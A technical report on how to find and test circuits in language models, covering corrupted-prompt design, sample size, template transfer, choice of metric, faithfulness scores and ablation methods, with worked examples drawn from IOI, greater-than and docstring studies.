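Before examining any component, the researcher sets some prompts aside for testing. Rai and colleagues used 600 prompts to find each circuit and another 200 to test it. A random split like this shows whether the circuit depends on particular names or objects, but not whether it depends on the wording, because both parts contain the same templates. Testing that requires holding out whole templates, for example by using ten to find the circuit and two others to test it. The test set should also include prompts that the model gets wrong, since a circuit tested only on right answers may not explain the mistakes.

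### The corrupted prompt defines the question

Because patching misses whatever the clean and corrupted prompts share, the corrupted prompt determines what a search can find. When Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on the three tasks, they used these corrupted prompts:

| Task | What the corrupted prompt changes | What the search can find | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Three new names, none repeated | Parts that carry the names or respond to the repeat | Parts that make the model expect a name |
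| Greater-than | The start year ends in 01 | Parts that carry the last two digits or favour later years | Parts that carry the century or make the model expect a year |
| Docstring | New argument names in both the definition and the docstring | Parts that match and copy names | Parts that respond only to "param", the layout or the position |

Conmy and colleagues found an extreme case in two tiny transformers whose weights were set by a compiler to run a known program. Some parts of these models depend only on a token's position, which is the same in the clean and corrupted prompts. ACDC recovered none of these parts until the researchers randomised the position embeddings in the corrupted runs.

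Two corrupted prompts can look alike but test different things. Starting from the clean prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", Conmy and colleagues changed all the names to get "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". Rai and colleagues changed only the second "John" to get "When Mary and John went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". Both papers describe these as the ABC prompts of the original IOI study, and both prompts contain three different names.

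The choice of which names to change matters because a language model reads from left to right, so its activations at each word depend only on that word and the ones before it. Changing only the second "John" tests which parts of the model respond to the repeated name, but it leaves everything before that word identical in both runs. The previous-token heads in the IOI circuit act earlier, at "went", so their output there is the same on both prompts and patching it changes nothing. Changing all the names can reveal these heads, but it also reveals parts that merely record which names are in the sentence.

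A corrupted prompt can also change too much. For addition, Rai and colleagues replaced both numbers, so "10 + 50 =" might become "27 + 13 =". This shows which parts of the model carry information about the numbers, but not which number each part uses. Changing one number at a time would show that.

The replacement word may have effects of its own. In the docstring study, swapping "param" for "arg" changed how head 0.2 behaved, even though the prompt kept its layout and its meaning to a programmer. The model also treats "self" very differently from an ordinary argument name.

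As a precaution, researchers can repeat the experiment with several replacement words. If patching a head matters for "arg" but not for four other words, the effect is probably specific to "arg". They can also make a change that should not matter, such as replacing "store" with "school" in an IOI prompt. If patching between those two prompts changes the logit difference between the names, the size of that change shows how large an effect irrelevant differences can cause.

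### How many prompts are enough

The docstring study used batches of 50 prompts. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on 100 greater-than prompts and 50 IOI prompts. The IOI prompts all came from a single template, although the original IOI study had 15 templates.

Small samples matter most for edges with modest effects. Suppose a hypothetical edge changes the metric by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between prompts, and the search keeps edges with an average effect above 0.01. With 50 prompts, the standard error is 0.014, and the search will wrongly drop the edge about 24% of the time. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.003, and the search will drop it less than once in a thousand runs. A model with tens of thousands of edges may have many this close to the threshold, so two searches on small samples can return noticeably different circuits.

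In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much a circuit changes when the prompts are resampled. They studied IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They made 100 new datasets from each original by bootstrapping, which means drawing prompts at random with repeats allowed, and reran the circuit search on each. They compared the resulting circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The average was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges.

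On average, these circuits also gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of prompts. Many were therefore poor explanations, and more faithful circuits might be more stable. But the search method is not the only source of the instability. For IOI in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues computed each edge's exact patching effect on each prompt instead of estimating it from gradients, and the effects still varied widely between prompts.

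Better estimates can help somewhat. Many recent studies, including Rai and colleagues' main experiments, use EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). This method moves the input from the corrupted to the clean prompt in small steps, then estimates an edge's effect by multiplying the average gradient by the total change in the edge's activation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* proposes multiplying each gradient by the change during its own step instead. Suppose an activation stays at 0 for the first half of the path, where the gradient is 4, and rises to 1 in the second half, where the gradient is 1. EAP-IG gives the edge a score of 2.5. The new method gives 1, which is how much the activation's change affected the output.

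The paper tested the new method and EAP-IG on four sets of 1,000 prompts drawn from about 10,000. The new method's circuits overlapped as much as EAP-IG's, and sometimes more.

Another approach keeps only the stable parts of a circuit. *Certified Circuits* (2026) includes a component only if its probability of selection passes a threshold, and leaves borderline components undecided. On 100 classes of images, circuits from different random seeds had an average Jaccard index of 0.973. The method still needs testing on the language tasks discussed here. Stability also would not make up for a bad dataset, since a search can return the same misleading circuit every time.

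No fixed number of prompts suits every task, but a researcher can split the discovery prompts in half, search on each half and compare the circuits. Rai and colleagues report an overlap (Jaccard index) of 0.580 between circuits found this way, against 0.026 for two random sets of the same size. If doubling the number of prompts raises the overlap, the sample was too small. If the overlap levels off at a low value, the researcher should report how often each edge appears across repeated searches and base the explanation on the edges that nearly always appear.

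### Whether one template is enough

More prompts from the same template cannot show what would happen with another wording. If an edge's average effect differs between templates, its uncertainty has two parts:

(standard error)² = (spread between templates)² / number of templates + (spread within templates)² / number of prompts

This assumes that the templates are a random sample of possible wordings and contribute equally many prompts. Suppose the effect of the invented edge above has a standard deviation of 0.1 within a template, and its average varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.03. A thousand prompts from one template then give a standard error of 0.030, while fifty prompts spread over ten templates give 0.017. The smaller dataset is more informative about the behaviour as a whole and takes a twentieth of the compute to run.

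Averaging over templates makes sense if the model handles them with roughly the same mechanism, but *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* argues that it often doesn't. The paper scored every edge separately for each of 1,000 prompts, built a circuit for each prompt, and compared the circuits across templates. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups with almost no overlap. It also reports different circuits for different templates on IOI and greater-than, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

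However, low overlap between circuits is weak evidence that their mechanisms differ. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen and colleagues, 2026), cited by Rai and colleagues, showed that several circuits with few edges in common can support the same task. A circuit found on a single prompt also includes whatever matters for that prompt's particular words. Testing whether a circuit found on one wording works on another is more informative.

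### Testing a circuit on other versions of its task

Rai and colleagues did this with 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, addition, recalling which object is in which box, and continuing a repeated list of names. They used GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaving out tasks that a model did badly. The variants changed the complexity of the prompt, its syntax or the kind of words in it, and they compared only variants that differed in one of these ways. They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant, keeping 5% of the model's edges.

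For each pair of variants, they tested both circuits on both sets of held-out prompts. A circuit failed to transfer if it scored below the circuit found on the target variant by more than a set margin. To calculate each variant's margin, they redrew the test prompts with replacement and rescored the same circuit, 2,000 times in pairs. The margin was the difference that 95% of these pairs stayed within, typically 5.6 percentage points. For each comparison, they used the larger of the two variants' margins.

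| Task | Variants | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 7 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 17 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated lists | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **32** | **43** | **86** | **7** |

Both circuits transferred in fewer than a third of the 136 pairs, so a circuit found on one version of a task may not explain another. But in 129 pairs (95%), at least one of the two circuits did about as well on the other variant as the circuit found on that variant. These results are compatible with a shared mechanism that the search recovered more completely from one set of prompts than from the other.

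The IOI results for GPT-2 small suggest that this happened. With EAP-IG, the circuit found on passive sentences scored 0.52 on those sentences, while the circuit found on ordinary BABA prompts scored 0.85 on them. On three other variants, the BABA circuit also outscored the circuit found on that variant's own prompts, including the ordinary mixture of both name orders (0.85 against 0.73). These gaps are larger than the usual margin for random variation because that margin covers only the choice of test prompts, not the chance that a new set of discovery prompts would have produced a better or worse circuit. A fairer test would repeat the search on fresh prompts from the same variant and use the differences between those circuits as the margin.

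The median edge overlap (Jaccard index) was 0.54 for pairs where both circuits transferred and 0.55 for pairs where only one did. Both are close to the 0.580 for two halves of a single variant, so much of the difference in edges may be sampling noise. The seven pairs where neither circuit transferred had a lower median of 0.45. These pairs are the best evidence that versions of a task can use different mechanisms.

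Three of those seven come from replacing the names in IOI prompts with letters, once in each model. Mary and John become "Person Y" and "Person X", and the prompt ends in "gave a drink to Person", with "Y" as the answer. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on names scored 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the circuit found on letters. On names, the letter circuit scored 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the name circuit. Direct patching gave the same pattern, so the gradient estimates probably did not cause it.

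This changes the structure of the prompt as well as the vocabulary, though Rai and colleagues describe it as a change of vocabulary only. The prompt now ends in "Person", which has already appeared before a letter three times. An induction head at the final "Person" could attend directly to those letters, whereas the standard prompt ends in "to" and provides no such cue, so a different circuit would be unsurprising. Prompts that use unusual names but still end in "to" would show more clearly whether the type of name matters.

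The fourth IOI pair, in Llama, compares prompts with three people to prompts with an extra sentence. In the three-person version, "John and Mary gave a drink to" should lead to "Sam". The other version is the standard prompt about Mary and John, with a sentence saying Mary was on the phone inserted before John hands over the drink. The answer is "Mary", but both names now occur twice, so choosing the unrepeated name no longer works. Wang and colleagues found earlier that GPT-2 small makes many more mistakes when a sentence repeats the recipient's name. Both versions were treated as IOI, but a short program that solved one would fail on the other.

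Passive sentences raise a similar problem. In "John was given a drink by", the missing name is the giver's, so the answer is no longer an indirect object, though it is still the unrepeated name. Whether this counts as the same behaviour depends on which rule the researcher wrote down at the start, and a failure to transfer to passive sentences means little until that rule is settled.

The remaining three pairs come from the boxes task, where the prompt lists eight boxes with an object in each and asks what one of them contains. All three pairs involve the last box. In Qwen, the circuit found on questions about the first box scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, compared with 0.93 for the circuit found on questions about the eighth. The circuits seem to change gradually along the list. Those for neighbouring positions had Jaccard indices of 0.60 to 0.76, while those for the first and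 last positions had an index of 0.41. This looks more like a mixture of mechanisms whose proportions change with position than eight separate mechanisms. It would fit a 2025 finding, cited by Rai and colleagues, that three interacting mechanisms contribute to this task.

A transfer score also needs a baseline. In Llama, the circuit for objects in boxes scored 0.50 on IOI, a different task. A score of 0.5 on a new version of the same task is therefore poor evidence of a shared mechanism, and the researcher should also test the circuit on an unrelated task. Li and Subramani (2026), also cited by Rai and colleagues, examine how consistent circuits are across the examples of a task and how specific they are to that task.

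### When one dataset contains several mechanisms

Searching for a circuit on many versions of a task at once does not remove the problem, because the search may combine their mechanisms. This happened when Rai and colleagues mixed an addition task with one about objects in boxes, and again when they mixed IOI with repeated lists in GPT-2 small. The circuit for repeated lists scored −0.47 on IOI, and the IOI circuit scored 0.24 on repeated lists. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.63 on each, about as well as the circuits found on the separate tasks.

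When IOI made up 30% of the mixed prompts, the combined circuit reached 88% of the score of a circuit found on IOI alone. At 40%, it matched that score. A second mechanism can therefore enter the circuit even if most of the prompts don't use it, but the circuit may only partly recover a mechanism that few prompts use.

Mixing tasks does not always produce a circuit that combines their mechanisms. With a cruder gradient method, two of the nine mixtures tested did not. In one of these, the circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on objects in boxes, so it in effect covered only addition. The experiments show that a faithful circuit can contain several mechanisms, but they don't measure how often this happens in datasets that researchers have not mixed on purpose.

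The remedy that Rai and colleagues propose is to group the prompts before searching for circuits. Their program does this in four steps:

1. Estimate the effect of every edge on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total effect.
3. Group the prompts whose sets of edges are similar.
4. Run the ordinary circuit search on each group.

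When the prompts came from a mixture of different tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task in all three models, although the program had no access to the task labels. The groups also separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred. In four of those pairs, the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants, and a fifth pair showed the same pattern more weakly. Random groups produced this pattern in two of the seven pairs.

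For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones. On mixtures within a single task, the program's automatic rule for setting the number of groups typically chose ten when there were only two or three variants. The researchers therefore supplied the correct number, which somebody exploring an unfamiliar behaviour would not know.

A clean separation between groups doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ. For repeated lists in Llama, 199 of the 200 prompts in one group came from the simplest variant, yet the circuits for all the list variants transferred to one another. The grouping reflected a real difference in how strongly edges affect the answer, but the same circuit could handle both the simplest variant and the others. Groups are best used to suggest which prompts to compare, with the transfer test showing whether the difference matters.

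Franco and colleagues (2026), cited by Rai and colleagues, go further. They found several circuits for IOI and recommend starting with circuits for individual prompts, rather than one for the whole dataset, and then choosing representative ones. This avoids averaging over different mechanisms, but a circuit for one prompt is more likely to reflect quirks of that prompt's wording. The researcher still has to decide which differences between prompts are worth explaining.

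The researcher knows which template each generated prompt came from, so a simpler first check is to report the circuit's score on every template, including those held back from the search. An average can hide complete failure on some templates. A circuit that matches the model perfectly on 13 of 15 templates and scores zero on the other two averages 0.87, the same as a circuit that scores 0.87 on all 15. If two templates fail, the researcher can search for a circuit on those separately and test whether either circuit works on the other's templates. If neither does, the researcher should either describe two circuits or restrict the claim to the wordings that the first circuit explains.

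## Choosing a metric and an ablation

After writing the prompts, a researcher has to choose a metric to score the model's answers and a way to switch components off. These choices can reverse the verdict on a circuit. Under resample ablation, the eight docstring heads that Heimersheim and Janiak found kept three quarters of the model's accuracy, but when Conmy and colleagues measured logit difference, the same heads gave a wrong name a higher logit than the correct one on average.

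### Four metrics

| Metric | Formula | Suits | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | logit(right) − logit(wrong) | IOI | Changes that affect both answers equally, and every other token |
| Probability difference | Σ *p*(valid) − Σ *p*(invalid) | Greater-than | Which of the valid answers the model prefers |
| Top-answer accuracy | Share of prompts on which the right answer ranks first | A final check of the docstring circuit | Any change that leaves the top answer in place |
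| KL divergence | Σ *p*(*y*) ln(*p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*)) over all tokens *y* | Any next-token task, even without labelled answers | Whether a change helps or harms the answer |

In the last formula, *p* is the full model's probability and *q* is the circuit's.

Logit difference works well for finding individual components because their contributions roughly add up. A head that always lowers a repeated name's logit by 1 adds 1 to the IOI logit difference, whatever the rest of the model does. Its effect on probability depends on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by one percentage point or by 40. Probability difference therefore exaggerates components that act when the probability is intermediate and understates those that act when it is near 0 or 1. Researchers accept this drawback for greater-than because the task has no natural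 pair of tokens to compare.

Accuracy is the worst of the four metrics for finding components. Suppose the logit difference is 3 and four heads contribute 1 each. Ablating any one of them leaves the right answer with the higher logit, so all four look irrelevant. If other ablations have already reduced the difference to 0.5, ablating the next head changes the answer, and that head looks responsible for the whole drop in accuracy. Accuracy makes more sense once the circuit is complete and the researcher mainly wants to know whether it still gets the answer right.

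KL divergence compares the whole output, so it doesn't require a list of right answers. Conmy and colleagues measured both KL divergence and the usual metric for each task on the circuits that had been found by hand.

| Hand-found circuit | Usual metric, full model | Usual metric, circuit | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 4.11 | 3.24 | 0.44 |
| Greater-than | 84% | 72% | 0.078 |
| Docstring, 37 edges | 0.48 | −1.6 | 1.1 |

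A divergence of 0.44 means that, on a geometric average over the model's predictions, the circuit gives a token about 64% of the probability the model gives it. For greater-than, the average is about 92%. The two circuits keep similar shares of their usual metrics (79% and 86%), but the IOI circuit's output distribution differs much more from the model's. This is probably because valid and invalid years together receive nearly all of GPT-2's probability after "17", whereas half of its probability after "gave a drink to" goes to tokens other than the right name.

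KL divergence can also miss important errors, because it gives little weight to unlikely tokens. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.04 and "John" 0.01, and the circuit swaps these probabilities. The circuit ranks the wrong name higher, but the divergence is only 0.04, a tenth of the divergence of the hand-found IOI circuit.

### How a circuit can score above 100%

Researchers often rescale a metric *m* so that they can compare circuits across tasks. Rai and colleagues use normalised faithfulness:

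faithfulness = (*m*(C) − *m*(empty)) / (*m*(full) − *m*(empty))

C is the circuit, and "empty" is the model with every component ablated. The circuit scores 1 if it matches the full model and 0 if it matches the empty one, but the score can also fall below 0 or above 1.

The greater-than circuit's probability difference was 72.7%, against 81.7% for the full model, a ratio of 0.89. Subtracting the empty value from both gives a normalised faithfulness of 0.93 if the empty value is about −40%, as O'Neill and Bui measured with every head corrupted.

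A strongly negative empty value can also inflate the faithfulness of a circuit that does nothing useful. In the invented Colosseum example near the start of the report, the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris" was 5.0 on the clean prompt and −4.0 on the corrupted one. A circuit so damaged that it scored both cities equally would have a logit difference of 0 and a faithfulness of 4/9, or 44%. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about the same effect when researchers patch clean values into a corrupted run, and advise checking the two answers separately.

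A circuit can also have a higher logit difference than the full model while reproducing the model's output badly. Here are two invented circuits on one IOI prompt. The empty model has a logit difference of 0, and tokens in the "other" row keep their relative probabilities.

| | Full model | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.470 |
| "John" | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.026 |
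| "the" | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.290 |
| Other tokens | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.214 |
| **Logit difference** | **3.22** | **3.81** | **2.89** |
| **Normalised faithfulness** | **100%** | **118%** | **90%** |
| **KL divergence** | **0** | **0.61** | **0.002** |

The full model and both circuits put "Mary" first, so accuracy can't separate them. Circuit A has a larger logit difference than the full model, so on that metric it appears to explain more than all of the behaviour. But the full model is quite likely to continue with "the", and circuit A has lost almost all of that tendency. Circuit B is clearly better if the claim is that the circuit behaves like GPT-2 on these prompts. Even if the claim concerns only the choice between the names, A is too confident.

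A circuit can have a higher logit difference than the full model without reproducing the model's output. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on the docstring model and got a 258-edge circuit with a logit difference of 0.58, compared with 0.48 for the full model, but the circuit's KL divergence from the full model was 0.33.

### Over-optimising a single metric

A search algorithm given logit difference as its target will exploit these gaps. In one IOI run of a modified early version of ACDC, Conmy and colleagues saw the circuit's logit difference range from 1.5 to 5.0, while the full model's was 3.55. In other experiments, some small circuits exceeded 15, but circuits with many edges did not reach such values. A logit difference of 15 means odds of more than three million to one in favour of the right name, compared with about 35 to one for GPT-2.

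When ACDC maximises logit difference, it deletes an edge if doing so lowers the score by less than the threshold. Deleting an edge that carries a negative name mover's output usually raises the score, so ACDC deletes it however low the threshold is. This largely explains why ACDC never recovered the negative name movers in these runs. The resulting circuit scores higher on IOI than GPT-2 does because it lacks the heads that lower GPT-2's score.

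Heimersheim and Nanda add that, as a result, a circuit with only half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones may match the model's score exactly, because the two omissions cancel. They call this an unsolved problem.

Conmy and colleagues found that matching the model's logit difference, instead of maximising it, was unstable. Suppose the model's logit difference is 3.55 and the circuit's has drifted up to 5.0. Deleting a name mover that contributes 1.0 brings the circuit closer to 3.55, so the algorithm discards it. If the circuit had been at 3.0, the algorithm would have kept the same name mover. The circuit it finds therefore depends on the order in which it tests the edges.

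KL divergence penalises departures from the full model's output in either direction, and Conmy and colleagues judged it the least flawed metric they tried. Even so, a search using it recovered the negative name movers only at a very low threshold, in a circuit of 443 edges that also included heads the IOI study had not found. This may be partly because, for small changes in the logits, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change. Raising the logit of a token with probability one half by 1.0 gives a divergence of 0.12, but raising it by 0.1 gives only 0.001, so a search can easily miss components with modest effects.

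The problem also affects scores that summarise circuits of many sizes. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) describes two such scores from a 2025 benchmark. CPR is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and CMD is the area between that curve and 1. A method whose circuits have a faithfulness of 1.2 at every size has a CPR of 1.2 and a CMD of 0.2, while a method whose circuits are always at 0.9 has a CPR of 0.9 and a CMD of 0.1. The first method does better on CPR, where higher is better, but worse on CMD, where lower is better. CMD is the appropriate score if the aim is to explain the model.

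### Completeness and minimality

A circuit can match the model perfectly and still leave out half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, and succeeds if either one works. C₁ is faithful by itself, but an explanation that mentions only C₁ wrongly implies that the model fails whenever C₁ does.

Their completeness test therefore compares the circuit C and the model M after removing the same components from both. Writing *F* for the average logit difference, it requires

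|*F*(C without K) − *F*(M without K)|

to be small for every set K of components in the circuit. If C is C₁ and K is all of C₁, the circuit has nothing left while the model still succeeds through C₂, so the test fails. Nobody can check every set, since even 26 heads have 67 million subsets. The gap of 3.09 mentioned earlier came from a greedy search, which built up damaging sets one head at a time.

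Minimality checks for useless parts. For each component *v*, there must be some set K for which removing *v* as well makes a clear difference:

|*F*(C without K and *v*) − *F*(C without K)|

(The formula in the paper's main text appears to contain a misprint, so this version follows a figure caption and agrees with the paper's example.) Every head in the IOI circuit passed, but the cut-off was only 1% of the model's logit difference, or about 0.04. Minimality is also much easier to pass than completeness, which has to hold for every set. It needs only one favourable set per head, and the researchers are free to look for it.

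Redundant parts of a circuit look useless when they are removed one at a time. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models further so that fewer edges carry a behaviour. In its IOI circuits, only 15% of the edges mattered when removed individually. Removing all of a circuit's edges together lowered accuracy to 0.52, whereas removing the same number of random edges left it at 0.98.

Recent papers often use "completeness" for a simpler test of this kind, in which you ablate only the circuit and see whether the behaviour disappears. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) puts the result on the same scale as faithfulness, so a perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. With the same approximate empty value as before, the greater-than circuit scores about 0.03, which is very good. *Slaying the Hydra* reverses the scale and calls the score "kill",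 where 1 means that removing the circuit does as much damage as removing everything.

This newer test covers only the case of the original test in which K is the whole circuit. It would catch the missing C₂, but it doesn't check whether smaller removals affect the circuit and the model alike. The full model also passes both the faithfulness test and the newer completeness test, so neither score means much without the size of the circuit.

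### The six choices in an ablation

Miller and colleagues break an ablation down into six choices. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same six choices. The final checks of the three standard circuits differed as follows.

| Choice | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Heads | Heads and MLPs | Heads |
| Component type | Nodes | Paths | Nodes |
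| Substituted value | Mean over ABC prompts | Value from a 01 prompt | Value from a corrupted prompt |
| Token positions | Separate | All together | All together |
| Direction | Corrupted into clean | Corrupted into clean | Corrupted into clean |
| Set ablated | Outside the circuit | Outside the circuit | Outside the circuit |

**Granularity** is the size of the units, from whole layers down to single neurons. It limits how detailed the claim can be.

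**Component type** determines how much of a unit's influence the ablation removes. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what one component receives. Keeping a node therefore keeps all its connections to the rest of the circuit, including any that the explanation doesn't mention. Conmy and colleagues counted 464 edges among the eight docstring heads, the input and the output. Heimersheim and Janiak had proposed an explanation that needed only 37, but had no software to test those separately. With all 464 edges, the logit difference was −0.62 and the KL divergence was 0.83. With the 37, which also leave out heads 0.2 and 0.4, the figures were −1.6 and 1.1.

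The substituted value determines which information disappears. Besides zero, mean and resample ablation, researchers have added Gaussian noise to the token embeddings, or used "optimal ablation", which replaces an activation with the constant that least harms the model's predictions. Resampling can also add information that misleads the model. Miller and colleagues show this with a task in which a 2.8-billion-parameter model names an athlete's sport from three options. Accuracy was about 33%, the same as guessing, when they mean-ablated the whole model, but 0% when they resample-ablated it, because every corrupted prompt named an athlete from a different sport. The hand-found circuit for this task also scored 0% under resampling, although its discoverers were only trying to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find everything the task needs.

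**Token positions** matter when a circuit includes a head only at certain positions in the prompt. The docstring explanation assigned each head to particular positions, but the final check left the heads intact at every position.

**Direction** and **set** together determine what a successful result looks like.

| Starting run | What the researcher patches | Result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
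| Clean | Corrupted values into the circuit | The behaviour disappears |
| Clean | Corrupted values into everything else | The behaviour survives |
| Corrupted | Clean values into the circuit | The behaviour returns |
| Corrupted | Clean values into everything else | The behaviour stays absent |

The second and third tests both check whether the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, but the third is easier to pass. In the third test, a researcher restores a head's clean output in a corrupted run, and components outside the circuit can receive that output and pass it on. In the second, those components carry corrupted values, so clean information can reach the answer only through the circuit.

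### How much the scores move

Miller and colleagues varied these choices for the published IOI circuit, which originally scored 87% of the model's logit difference. When they ablated edges instead of nodes and kept the circuit's token positions, the median score rose well above 100%, so the circuit's logit difference in favour of the right name was typically larger than GPT-2's. This result is awkward because this version matches the IOI paper's claim most closely. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position, instead of following the circuit's own positions, also lowered the score.

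The score was also higher on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts, and it rose steadily with the number of ABC prompts used to compute the mean. Wang and colleagues had used about seven for each template. A mean over so few prompts probably still contains traces of particular names, which add noise.

The score also depends on whether one averages before or after computing the percentage. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences, then computed the percentage. Miller and colleagues got much higher scores when they computed a percentage for each prompt, then averaged the percentages. An example with three invented prompts shows why.

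| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 80% |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 85% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 500% |
| **Average** | **3.03** | **2.63** | **222%** |

Dividing the averages gives 87%, while averaging the percentages gives 222%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the third prompt, where the model scores the two answers almost equally, and dividing by that small gap inflates a small error. Averaging before dividing is therefore sounder. On the real IOI prompts, some percentages ran into the tens of thousands.

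However, averaging can hide errors that cancel. A circuit that scores 6 on one prompt and 1 on another has the same average as a model that scores 3.5 on both. Even without the outliers, the middle half of the IOI percentages spanned up to 50 points. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average. Plotting the circuit's logit difference against the model's for every prompt would show both without dividing by anything.

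The docstring circuit was just as sensitive to how it was tested. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges, it did much better with mean values than with resampled ones. They point out that Heimersheim and Janiak might have trusted their circuit more if they had tested it with mean values, and less if they had used resampled ones. Restricting the heads to their stated positions also changed the scores considerably, and the low scores suggest that the heads contribute at other positions in the prompt too.

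The substituted value affects the search for a circuit as well as the final test. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC twice on the docstring task, maximising logit difference with the same threshold both times. With corrupted values, it returned a circuit with 98 edges, a logit difference of 0.32 and a KL divergence of 0.67. With zeros, it returned a larger but far worse circuit, with 177 edges, a logit difference of about −2.9 and a KL divergence of 3.35.

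Newer models show the same sensitivity. *Circuit Condensation* found its circuits by substituting values from corrupted prompts, then tested some of them with mean ablation. The docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while the one in Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92. *Circuit Condensation* suggests circuits become more sensitive as the researcher ablates more of the model. That seems plausible, since a smaller circuit receives more substituted inputs.

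The type of ablation doesn't always matter. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned, from examples in its prompt, to add one to every sum. Ablating certain heads made the model return to ordinary addition on every prompt, whether the heads' outputs were replaced with zero, a mean or a value matched to the individual prompt.

### Why direction changes what a search finds

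Corrupting a clean run and restoring a corrupted one can reveal different components, as in the two-head example near the start of the report. The table shows the outcomes for a component C that needs signals from both A and B (AND) or from either one (OR).

| Experiment | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run, corrupt A only | Answer lost | Answer kept |
| Clean run, corrupt A and B | Answer lost | Answer lost |
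| Corrupted run, restore A only | Still wrong | Answer restored |
| Corrupted run, restore A and B | Answer restored | Answer restored |

Patching C itself changes the answer in every case, because nothing else passes the answer on.

Heimersheim and Nanda work through an AND example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that receives both words raises the logit of "Prize". Corrupting parts of a clean run shows that the head, the neuron and both word embeddings are necessary. Restoring the neuron alone in a corrupted run brings "Prize" back, because the neuron's restored output already contains the result of everything before it. Restoring the head alone does nothing, because the neuron still lacks "Peace". A researcher who only restored values might therefore overlook the head and the embeddings.

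OR arrangements cause trouble for automated searches too. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer in which two heads output *x* and *y* and an MLP computes

1 − max(0, 1 − *x* − *y*)

The output equals 1 if either head outputs 1. ACDC corrupts edges in a clean run, so it found that corrupting the first head made no difference and deleted it. This made the second head essential, so ACDC kept it. The resulting circuit was faithful but contained only one of the two equivalent heads. A gradient-based method found neither, because when both heads output 1, a small change to either has no effect on the output.

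Redundancy in language models is usually less exact. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that backup components made up for about 70% of a lost contribution, which leaves about 30% for the experiment to detect. In IOI, though, other components compensated almost completely for the loss of the name movers. When a search in one direction finds surprisingly little, it makes sense to patch in the other direction or ablate several suspected components together.

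### Fixing the claim first

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts does not determine a best circuit by itself, because the ablation is part of the task. Their clearest evidence comes from one of the compiled models in which ACDC had missed the parts that depend only on position. The circuit needs a particular edge under zero ablation, which destroys the position information the edge carries, but not under resample ablation, which leaves that information intact. Both circuits are correct, each for the task defined by its ablation.

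This does not make faithfulness scores arbitrary. When Miller and colleagues judged the three search methods by the circuit that resample ablation requires, all three recovered it perfectly. The practical response is to write down the claim before running the test, then choose the metric and ablation that could prove it wrong.

| Claim | Main test |
|---|---|
| These heads choose between the two names | Ablate the other heads using ABC prompts; measure logit difference |
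| These edges are enough to favour later years | Ablate all other edges using 01 prompts; measure probability difference |
| The circuit reproduces the model's whole output on these prompts | Ablate everything else; measure KL divergence |
| The model depends on this circuit | Ablate the circuit; see whether the metric falls to its empty value |
| These components make the model expect a name | Use corrupted prompts that do not call for a name; measure the total probability of names |

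Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for the last of these claims, but it also removes the constant offsets that later components rely on, so the circuit may include parts that have little to do with names. A better-matched corruption would change "John gave a drink to" to "John gave a drink of", where the next word should be something like "water".

Advice on the rest of the set-up has become less prescriptive. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared resampling with noise, logit difference with probability, and patching one layer with patching several, to recommend good defaults. Miller and colleagues covered more choices and declined to name one correct method, but they insist that claims about edges be tested at the level of edges, and claims about particular token positions at those positions.

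Recent papers have not settled on a standard ablation either. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) prefers mean ablation because patching from other prompts gave good scores too easily and led to unsatisfying circuits. Miller and colleagues instead found resampling to be the harder test. The rankings may differ because of the reference text, since a closely matched corrupted prompt preserves information that an average over varied text would remove. A description of mean ablation is therefore incomplete without what the mean was taken over.

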